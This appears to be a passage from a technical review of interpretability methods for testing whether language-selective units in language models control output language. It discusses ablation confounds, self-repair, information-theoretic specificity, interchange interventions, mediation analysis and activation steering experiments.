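For a typical component, about eight ninths of the damage from zeroing was spoofing, meaning that the zero misled later layers. The true share could be higher, because even the best constant may mislead later layers a little. But the proportions may not hold for language-selective units, because this was one task in one small model, and heads and blocks are much larger than single neurons.

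In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), researchers looked for a small part of a model that could still do a task with everything else ablated. They had to keep more components when they ablated the rest by setting them to zero. We would expect this if zeroing even an irrelevant component disturbs the relevant ones. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) regards zero as a principled choice only for components that are normally zero, such as learned sparse features.

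For language-selective units, the choice of texts matters too. The unit in the example has a mean of 3 on French text, and the best constant for French text is probably also close to 3. Fixing the unit at that value would barely change the model's French, even if later layers depend on the unit to distinguish French from English, because the constant removes information about the particular French text but still indicates that the text is French.

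A mean over other languages has the opposite fault, because later layers then receive the signal that normally accompanies English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* used such means, and the resulting heavy damage to English may reflect the English-selective neurons' power to push the model away from English more than what the model loses without them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. They compare a unit's activity on two matched prompts that differ only in the feature of interest. To apply this to languages, let $a_F$ be a unit's activity on a French sentence, $a_E$ its activity on the English translation, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Fixing the unit at $v$ while the model reads the French sentence is then a dose of

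$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a_E - a_F}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit at its French level, 0 puts it halfway, and −1 puts it at its English level. The units in this table are invented.

| Unit | Activity on French | Activity on English | Dose from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Zeroing pushes unit A well past its English level but does not change unit C, although C distinguishes the two languages just as reliably. Zeroing all three units therefore gives each a different treatment. Replacing activities with means does not solve this. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, where models judged statements true or false, using a mean was neutral on average but gave doses as large as 5.1 on some pairs, because the formula divides by the difference between the pair's activities, which was small in those cases.

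### Redundancy

Suppose that a model writes French whenever either of two units is active, and that a French prompt activates both. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, because the other is still active. The model stops writing French only when both are off. An experimenter who tests one unit at a time can correctly report that neither is necessary, but would be wrong to conclude that neither helps produce French.

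Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has more than one cause and each would have been enough on its own. Mueller's example is two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. He expects such cases to be common in neural networks, since researchers can often remove many parts of a network with little loss of performance. Testing every combination of units soon becomes impossible, because even 20 units have about a million subsets.

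Mueller also suggests a remedy that takes less computation, which is to activate units as well as ablate them. After an English prompt, both units in the example are off, and turning on either one would make the model output French. Activation would therefore find two causes that ablating one unit at a time had missed.

Zeroing thousands of French-selective units together prevents them from compensating for one another, but a unit outside the set could still do the same job. That unit might also be active on Spanish and Italian, which would make its LAPE score too high for selection. It might also belong to an attention head, and many of these studies don't ablate attention heads.

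### Later layers can compensate

Other parts of the model may also change what they do after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to attention in the middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the score that the model's preferred token had lost, so a 10-point loss from removing a layer's own contribution would shrink to about 3 points.

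Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models compensate for the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied so much between tokens that it sometimes exceeded the effect lost. Possibly 30% of it came from the model rescaling its running vector to a standard size before scoring the tokens. Removing a head that pushes in the same direction as the others shortens that vector, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. In a small model, zeroing one head could even raise the correct token's score, although the head had been supporting that token.

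More recent studies differ on whether the compensating parts are dormant until they are needed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested GPT-2 small again on the sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads contribute heavily to writing the right name, which the intact model scores 2.57 points above the wrong one. Removing all three lowered this margin only to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately.

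To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew after the main heads were removed. They also removed the main heads while holding the eight backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups could not compensate, and the model lost another 0.57 points. The method is less precise outside this well-studied case. Its results agreed with a separate measure of compensation in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

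Ahmad and colleagues argue that, in the cases they studied, nothing switches on. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the true-or-false judgement. They then varied the dose to those neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later components. For 68 of these, the contribution followed a sloping straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

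In 52 cases $\gamma$ was negative, so the component's support for the judgement rose as the main neurons' signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. Many counterweights opposed the judgement in the intact model, so what looks like repair is that opposition weakening. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, typically to within 9% of the component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those models, but it comes from one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that dormant backups may exist elsewhere.

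*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports two kinds of compensation in Pythia-410M, another small model. As the researchers removed ten attention heads one after another, backup activity grew, and heads that normally lower the answer's score did so less and less. By the tenth removal, those heads had almost stopped lowering the score, so they could compensate little further. A model might therefore tolerate the loss of its first few hundred French-selective units, then fail abruptly when this kind of compensation runs out.

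None of these experiments ablated language-selective units, so they don't show how much compensation to expect there. Still, the harm to French after an ablation may understate what the units contributed, either because backup components become more active or because components that counteracted the units become less active.

### Random units can be too quiet

Researchers often compare their chosen units with a random set of the same size. For units chosen by LAPE, this test can be too easy, because LAPE keeps only units that are often active in some language, while most random units are much less active.

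Suppose 1,000 French-selective neurons are active on 60% of French tokens, with an average strength of 2 when active, and 1,000 random neurons are active on 10%, with an average strength of 1. Zeroing the French-selective neurons reduces total activity by an average of 1,200 per French token, twelve times the reduction of 100 from zeroing the same number of random neurons.

Comparing the effects on French and Spanish does not solve this problem, because the French-selective neurons are nearly inactive on Spanish text and zeroing them hardly disturbs the model there. The damage could therefore be selective for French even if most of it came from later layers receiving abnormal input.

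A fairer control would use neurons from the same layers that are about as active on French text, and would disturb the running vector by the same amount. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* came close with its equally large shifts of random neurons in the same layers, which did little damage. (Random sets can also be too harsh a control if, as probably happened in the CRANE study, they include units that every language uses.)

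Gong and colleagues chose their controls from 5,000 random sets of three heads. They kept the 16 sets that best matched the main heads in depth, in the damage caused by removing them and in how much their removal changed the output. When they removed these controls, their method ranked the known backups no better than chance, scoring 0.40 where chance is 0.5. Removing the main heads gave 0.94. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

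### Matching the overall loss

Cui and colleagues faced general damage on a much larger scale. They tested how well the internal activity of six language models predicted brain scans of 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French listening to *The Little Prince*. When they zeroed the weights that mattered for all three languages, the correlation between the predictions and the scans fell by 60%.

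Those weights might support whatever the models have in common with the brain, but a lesioned model may also predict brain activity badly simply because it has stopped working. The same kind of lesion had raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity to 3.8 million. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this confound. Their random lesion fully rules it out only if it degrades the model as much. They propose two further controls but did not run them.

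The first is a dose-response test, which varies the size of the lesion. For French, the experimenter could zero 1%, 5% and 20% of the French-selective units, or gradually move all of them from their French activation level towards their English one. If the share of answers in French falls steadily while the answers stay fluent, general breakdown is an unlikely cause. If the answers stay in French until they turn into gibberish, breakdown is the better explanation. If the share barely changes over a wide range of lesion sizes and the model then suddenly switches to another language, the result is harder to interpret, because redundancy could produce this pattern.

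The second control matches the overall loss of performance. Suppose zeroing the French-selective units raises perplexity by an average of 20% across all languages and lowers the share of French prompts answered in French from 98% to 60%. Zeroing a random set of the same size raises perplexity by 1% and leaves the share at 98%. The experimenter should enlarge the random set until zeroing it also raises perplexity by 20%. If the share of French answers falls to about 60% again, general damage is enough to explain the original result. If the share stays near 98%, the original fall depended on which units were zeroed.

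General damage is a weaker objection to Cui and colleagues' other lesions, which targeted weights especially important for one language. In the Mistral model that they describe in detail, each lesion did the most harm to predictions for native speakers of the matching language, a pattern that general damage alone would not easily produce. But the effects overlapped, and the English and French lesions affected English and French speakers more than Chinese speakers.

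### Units with several roles

Cui and colleagues call weights "language-specific" if their importance is higher for one language, and they warn that other languages may use the same weights. Similarly, the label "the unit for French" may describe only part of what a unit does. A unit that responds to accented letters would be active on much French text, but also on Portuguese and Vietnamese text and on the English word "café". In a test of only French, English and Chinese, ablating this unit would probably harm French most, so the label would fit the results despite being incomplete.

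The choice of test material can hide differences between units. Mueller gives the example of one unit that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones. Both may help a model predict the names of countries, so they could look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, though more varied texts would distinguish them.

A unit's effect on word scores is also an unreliable guide to its role. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that strongly raised or lowered the scores of words about truth or falsehood. Some had no effect on the model's true-or-false judgement, and others worked against it. A unit that raises the scores of French words might likewise not affect whether the model writes French.

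Ablating a unit removes everything it does. If the model's French gets worse, the cause may be the loss of a spelling or punctuation function unrelated to choosing the language.

### What a neurologist cannot do

Experimenters can check for most of these problems, so ablation can still be useful. McGrath and colleagues point out that causal analysis of a neural network has almost the opposite difficulties from causal analysis elsewhere. Researchers know every connection, can read all the activity and can make as many interventions as they like. They can ablate exactly the units they choose, and undoing the ablation restores the original model.

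Gong and colleagues could stop the backups from responding and measure how much their response had contributed. Ahmad and colleagues could test eight intervention strengths on the same neurons with the same prompts. Neurologists can't repeat a patient's stroke at half the strength, or keep activity in the rest of the brain fixed while it happens.

Researchers can control how a model becomes bilingual. In patients, the age at which they learned a language is hard to separate from how much they used it. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, trained small models, each on one of 15 first languages, and introduced English at a chosen point in training. They collected 64 million sentences in each language and filtered out those that mixed languages, to reduce the chance that stray English in the first-language text would distort the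 comparison.

Even with exact control over an ablation, an experimenter still has to choose which parts to ablate. McGrath and colleagues note that individual parameters have no obvious meaning and that the right unit of analysis is still unclear. When Issam and colleagues ablated parts of their bilingual models, they traced the first language's influence on English grammar to attention units in the deep layers rather than to feed-forward units. An experimenter who ablated only feed-forward neurons, as many searches for language-selective units do, would have missed that influence.

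## Which experiments could show control rather than dependence?

The philosopher James Woodward uses a radio to explain how two causes of the same effect can differ in specificity. The on-off switch determines whether the listener hears anything, and the tuning dial determines which station they hear. The dial is the more specific cause because it gives finer control over what the listener hears, although it has no effect while the radio is off.

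Ablation compares only two states of a set of language-selective units, normal and off. If the units control the output language, setting their activations to other values should also change the language of the answer. Each setting should produce a different language without changing the answer's content.

### Measuring control in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a way to put a number on this difference. They measure how much the setting of a cause tells us about its effect:

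$$I(\hat{C}; E) = \sum_c p(\hat{c}) \sum_e p(e \mid \hat{c})\, \log_2 \frac{p(e \mid \hat{c})}{p(e)}$$

Here $c$ is a setting of the cause and $e$ is an outcome. The hat means that the experimenter sets the cause rather than just observing it.

A French prompt activates the French-selective units and also makes a French answer likely, so an observer could predict the output language from the units even if they had no influence on it. Simoes (2024) warns that ordinary information measures can mislead in this way when something else affects both variables. If the experimenter sets the units' activity, the prompt no longer determines it.

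An ablation experiment has two settings, units intact or units ablated, so it can show at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of control over the output language. Choosing among 21 equally likely languages, the number in Gurgurov and colleagues' study, takes $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits. Even a perfect ablation, which always turned French answers into English ones, would demonstrate less than a quarter of that. This limit comes from the experiment rather than the units, since a radio dial tested in only two positions would also score at most 1 bit.

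The figure also depends on how often the experimenter uses each setting, as Griffiths and colleagues stress. If half the trials used the English setting and the rest were split equally among the other 20 languages, a perfect dial would score 3.2 bits instead of 4.4.

Gurgurov and colleagues' activation tests tried 21 settings, and in their best condition 55.4% of the answers were in the target language. If every language succeeded at that rate and the failures were spread evenly over the other languages, the choice of setting would provide about 1.5 bits of information about the output language. That is more than any two-state ablation could show, but only about a third of what full control would provide.

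A high score can still hide an untidy relationship. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that "specificity" covers at least two concepts and that information measures have mostly captured only one of them. Suppose that 42 settings of some units produced 21 languages, two settings for each. They would score the full 4.4 bits, although each language would have two settings. The variation of information adds up what remains uncertain in each direction:

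$$VI = H(C \mid E) + H(E \mid C)$$

The uncertainty about the setting that remains once the language is known would be 1 bit here, because two settings are still possible. It would be zero for a perfect one-to-one match. It would also be zero for a switch with only two settings, one for French and one for English, so a one-to-one match does not imply a wide choice of languages.

Neither number measures the content of the answers. An intervention that produced fluent Japanese on one setting and fluent Italian on another would score well even if none of the answers addressed the prompt.

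### A selector and a store that ablation cannot tell apart

Suppose a model reads a French question about the colour of snow, and only two answers are plausible. "Blanc" scores 3 and the English word "white" scores 2, so the softmax gives "blanc" a probability of 73%. The 3 points for "blanc" come from French-selective units, which could work in either of two ways.

In one design, the French-selective units act as a selector. They add 3 points to the score of the French word for whatever concept the rest of the model has computed, but store no words themselves. In the other design, the units store the words. Each French word has its own units, and those for "blanc" add the 3 points to its score.

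Zeroing all the French-selective units reduces the score of "blanc" to 0 and raises "white" to 88% in both designs. If the units are off in half the trials, the ablation carries 0.30 bits in both. Repeating the ablation, enlarging the sample or adding a control with random units would not distinguish between the two designs, because both predict the same results.

The experimenter now asks the question in English, so that the French-selective units are normally quiet, and sets them all to their typical level on French text. In the selector, this adds 3 points to "blanc", which becomes the more probable answer. In the store, it activates the units for every French word at once, so the scores of "noir" and "rouge" rise along with that of "blanc", and those of very common words such as "de" may rise more. The model writes French, but gives the right colour only by chance. A language identifier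 would label both outputs French, so the experimenter also has to check whether the answer is correct.

| Intervention | Selector | Store |
|---|---|---|
| French question, units off | "white" in 88% of answers | "white" in 88% of answers |
| English question, units at their French level | Usually "blanc" | French words, mostly wrong |

A real model may be harder to classify. If other parts of it already favour every word for white over every word for black, boosting all French words equally would also produce "blanc". But units that did this would count as a selector, because they would determine the output language without storing any words.

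### Swapping activity between two prompts

Setting all the units to an average level is a crude way to activate a store, because no real text would call for all those words at once. An interchange intervention avoids this by taking the units' activity from another prompt:

1. Run the model on one prompt and record the activity of the proposed selector.
2. Run it on a second prompt that differs in both language and content.
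3. During the second run, replace the selector's activity with the recorded activity.
4. Compare the answer with the one that a selector should produce.

Dumas and colleagues' experiment with single words was of this kind. They copied activity from a prompt that called for the Italian word for "book" into one that called for the Chinese word for "lemon", so each possible answer had a different meaning:

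| Answer after the swap | What the copied activity carried |
|---|---|
| Chinese word for "lemon" | Neither language nor concept |
| "Limone", Italian for "lemon" | Language only |
| Chinese word for "book" | Concept only |
| "Libro", Italian for "book" | Both |

At some middle layers, the usual answer was "limone", as a selector should produce. Activity copied from a store would have brought the word for "book" with it. But thousands of units contribute to the vector that Dumas and colleagues copied.

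To test whether a proposed set of units accounts for the result, an experimenter could first copy only their activity, then copy everything except their activity. If the units are the selector, the first copy should give "limone" and the second should leave the answer in Chinese. If both give Italian, the model has at least two ways of carrying information about the output language.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made a narrower swap, using learned sparse features in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had it complete a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, and replaced the features for that language with those for another. The model then gave the opposite in the new language. By editing other features, they could also change the word whose opposite it gave, or make it give a synonym instead. This suggests that the model represents the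 language at least partly separately from the task. However, the answer was again a single word, so the experiment does not show whether the same features would keep a long answer in French.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that learned features also only approximate the activity of the model they describe. It repeated several of Anthropic's experiments, including the one on opposites, with ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. None of the language-specific neurons it found controlled the output language alone.

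In the same study, changing one neuron's activity could change which kind of answer the model gave, although no neuron had a comparable effect on the language. The experiment used 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and varied the activity of one neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal level. For most of the questions, this changed the top answer from the capital (Austin) to the state (Texas). The language result therefore can't be explained by single neurons always being too weak to redirect an answer.

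This may be partly because only one or two words in the question about Dallas indicate that the answer should be a capital, whereas every word of a French question is evidence that the answer should be in French.

### How much of the effect passes through the units?

Changing a prompt from English to French normally changes the language of the answer. Mediation analysis estimates how much of that change passes through the proposed units. It requires prompts with the same content in both languages.

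Write $Y(p, u)$ for the share of French answers when the prompt is in language $p$ and the units have the activity they would normally have on the version in language $u$. With $E$ for English and $F$ for French, the experimenter measures three effects:

$$\text{Total: } Y(F,F) - Y(E,E)$$
$$\text{Through the units: } Y(E,F) - Y(E,E)$$
$$\text{By other routes: } Y(F,E) - Y(E,E)$$

To measure the effect through the units, researchers keep the prompt in English but give the units the activations they would have if it were French. To measure the effect by other routes, they use the French prompt and give the units the activations they would have if it were English. This resembles an ablation, except that the units' values suit the content of the prompt.

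The effects through the units and by other routes need not add up to the total. Suppose that English is 5 points ahead of French on an English prompt, and that a French prompt adds 4 points to French through the units and 4 by some other route, such as attention to the words of the prompt. The softmax gives these shares:

| Prompt | Units | French lead in points | French answers |
|---|---|---|---|
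| English | English | −5 | 1% |
| English | French | −1 | 27% |
| French | English | −1 | 27% |
| French | French | 3 | 95% |

Either route alone raises the share by about 26 percentage points, and both together raise it by about 95. An experimenter who only activated the units might conclude that they matter little, even though they supply half of the push towards French.

With other numbers, the same calculation can instead overstate the units' contribution. If English started only 3 points ahead and each route added 6 points to French, either route alone would bring French to 95%, so each would appear to account for almost all of the effect. Reporting the lead in points as well as the share of answers helps, because the contributions add up in points in both examples.

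Mediation analysis can also trace the steps within the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* distinguishes a neuron's direct effect on a later neuron from its total effect, which includes paths through neurons in between. If a set of French-selective neurons affects the output language only by activating a later set, holding the later set fixed would remove the effect.

### Testing a complete hypothesis

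A successful swap between two prompts might be a coincidence. Causal abstraction extends the test to many pairs by comparing the network with a small model built to match the hypothesis exactly. Here the small model has two variables, a concept and a language, and outputs the word for that concept in that language.

The experimenter matches the language variable in the small model to the proposed units in the network. For each pair of prompts, they change the variable and note the small model's answer, then make the corresponding swap in the units and check whether the network gives the same answer. The score is the share of pairs on which the two answers match.

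The rival account, that the units are a store, can also be written as a small model. It predicts that copying the units' activity from another prompt brings over that prompt's word as well as its language, so the output should be "libro" where the selector model predicts "limone". Scoring both models on the same swaps would then test the two accounts against each other.

Only pairs of prompts that differ in both language and content should count. If both prompts are in the same language, the selector model predicts no change, so units that do nothing will pass the test. With only two languages, half of all random pairs would have this problem. The experimenter should also test the units on pairs that were not used to choose them, since a search through enough combinations of units will usually find one that works on the pairs used in the search.

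Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard in *Neural FOXP2*. They hypothesize that intervening on a small set of internal units predictably changes the output language while preserving the meaning of the task. They test whether a feature is necessary by ablating it and whether it is sufficient by forcing it on. They also call for a control with transliterated text to rule out features that only track the script.

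To find candidate features for Hindi, they wrote prompts with the same meaning in English and Hindi and measured how much more active each feature was on the Hindi version. They then gave each feature a small push on prompts that did not name a language, and measured how much probability moved from English tokens to Hindi ones over the first three tokens of the answer. They multiplied the two measurements, counting negative values as zero. A feature that responds strongly to Hindi but does not affect the output therefore scores zero, which addresses the main weakness of selecting units by activity.

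Saha and colleagues report that steering the selected features made Hindi or Spanish the default language in Llama 3 8B and improved its performance in translation, question answering, inference and summarisation. But the selection step would also find features that store a language's words rather than control which language the model uses, because a feature that holds common Hindi words makes Hindi tokens more likely whatever the question. The better task scores do not rule this out, because staying in Hindi may be enough to raise them. An experiment could distinguish control from storage by forcing a feature on and checking whether each answer keeps its meaning.

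### Steering along one direction

Srivastav tested control directly in August 2026 by shifting Qwen 3.5-2B's activations along the direction that separates English from Chinese while the model wrote. He had found this direction for each layer using 20,000 matched pairs of sentences from United Nations documents.

As a control, he moved the vector the same distance in random directions. The table gives the share of Chinese characters in the output when he intervened at layer 18 of 24.

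| Prompts | No intervention | Language direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 99.4% | 2.7% |
| Chinese | 89.0% | 0.1% | 86.6% |

Pushing along the language direction was therefore enough to change the script of the output, and the size of the push does not explain the effect. The control gave a less clear result in Llama 3.2 1B, where random pushes in the late layers also partly changed the language.

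However, a random direction is a weak control. The vectors in Qwen have 2,048 dimensions, and a random direction in so large a space is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses. A more informative control would be to push the model equally far along a direction with another meaning, such as the one that separates English from Spanish, and check that Chinese does not appear.

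The steering was also strong. A strength of 1 moves the vector by the average distance between English and Chinese text, but the 99.4% result used a strength of 5. At layer 17, a strength of 3 gave 94.9% Chinese characters with little repetition. These settings are outside the usual range, so later layers may have responded to a stronger signal than ordinary Chinese text ever produces.

Srivastav repeated the steering with English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, and reached a Spanish score of 100% on a language identifier, so script alone cannot explain the effect. But each direction separates only one pair of languages, and 21 languages make 210 pairs. The layers that responded best also differed. Steering from English to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and again at 17 to 21, while steering to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 and met strong resistance at layer 12. Language control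 therefore seems to involve several mechanisms rather than one, although directions for several languages might share a common set of dimensions.

The study did not measure whether steering preserved the content of the answers, and its samples suggest that it sometimes did not. One Chinese prompt was a news report that the Nobel committee had given up trying to reach Bob Dylan about his 2016 prize. Without steering, the model answered in Chinese that Dylan had won the prize but that the committee had never stopped trying to reach him. When steered towards English at layer 18, the model answered that Dylan had never won the prize.

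In another sample, by contrast, Llama refused a harmful request in Spanish and still refused after being steered towards English. Srivastav concludes that the direction controls linguistic form without disturbing the model's safety behaviour. One refusal is weak evidence for that, and refusals are easy to preserve because they need few details from the prompt.

### A choice or its expression

Removing the language direction from Qwen eliminated most of the Chinese, but only at the last layer. In Llama, removing it at the last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters from 93.4% to 26%. The last layer may determine the output language, or it may only express what earlier layers have already determined.

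After the last layer, only the final scoring remains. If the direction points towards the output vectors of Chinese tokens, removing it there lowers the scores of those tokens, whatever led the model to favour Chinese. The lower scores therefore don't show that the direction controls which language the model uses.

Steering at that layer fits the same account. A strength of only 0.5 made 98.1% of the characters Chinese, although Srivastav found that text steered at the last layer tended to collapse into repetition. An equal push to all Chinese tokens could have this effect if the right Chinese words were already among the most probable.

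Removing the direction in the early and middle layers changed nothing, but this does not rule out that the language is settled there. The removal set the vector's position along the direction to its average over English and Chinese text, which is a neutral value rather than an English one. Later layers could have recovered the language from other directions or from the words of the prompt. Srivastav suspects that the model encodes the language redundantly. Steering towards English did work in the middle layers, which shows that later layers can respond to a language signal at that depth.

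A mediation test could connect the two findings. The experimenter would steer towards Chinese at layer 18 while holding the language direction in the last layer at its English value. If the answer stayed in English, the steering would work through the last layer, which would appear to be where the choice of language is expressed. If the answer was still in Chinese, the steering would affect the output in some other way.

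Word order offers another test. Suppose the answer to an English question is "white house", which in French is "maison blanche". If an intervention only translates the word that earlier layers have already prepared, the answer will tend to begin with "blanche", the French for "white". If the intervention changes the language before the model prepares that word, the answer should begin with "maison". The first word is the most informative because the early layers can respond to the French already in the text when the model produces later words.

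### Tests for a claim of control

An experiment that passed only one of the following tests would leave other explanations open.

| Test | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Set the units to the levels of several languages in turn, on prompts that normally get an English answer | The model needs the units for one language, and English is what remains without them |
| Copy the units' activity from a prompt about something else, and check that the answer keeps its own content | The units store words |
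| Make an equally large change to other units that are just as active, or along another meaningful direction | Any large disturbance changes the language |
| Try several settings within the units' normal range | The later layers broke down on abnormal input |
| Compare languages that share a script, and one language in two scripts | The units choose the script |
| Hold the units at their English level on a French prompt | Other routes settle the language without them |
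| Intervene before the last layer, and check the word order of the answer | The units only express an earlier choice |
| Use new prompts that call for long answers | The experimenter picked units that happened to work on a few short ones |
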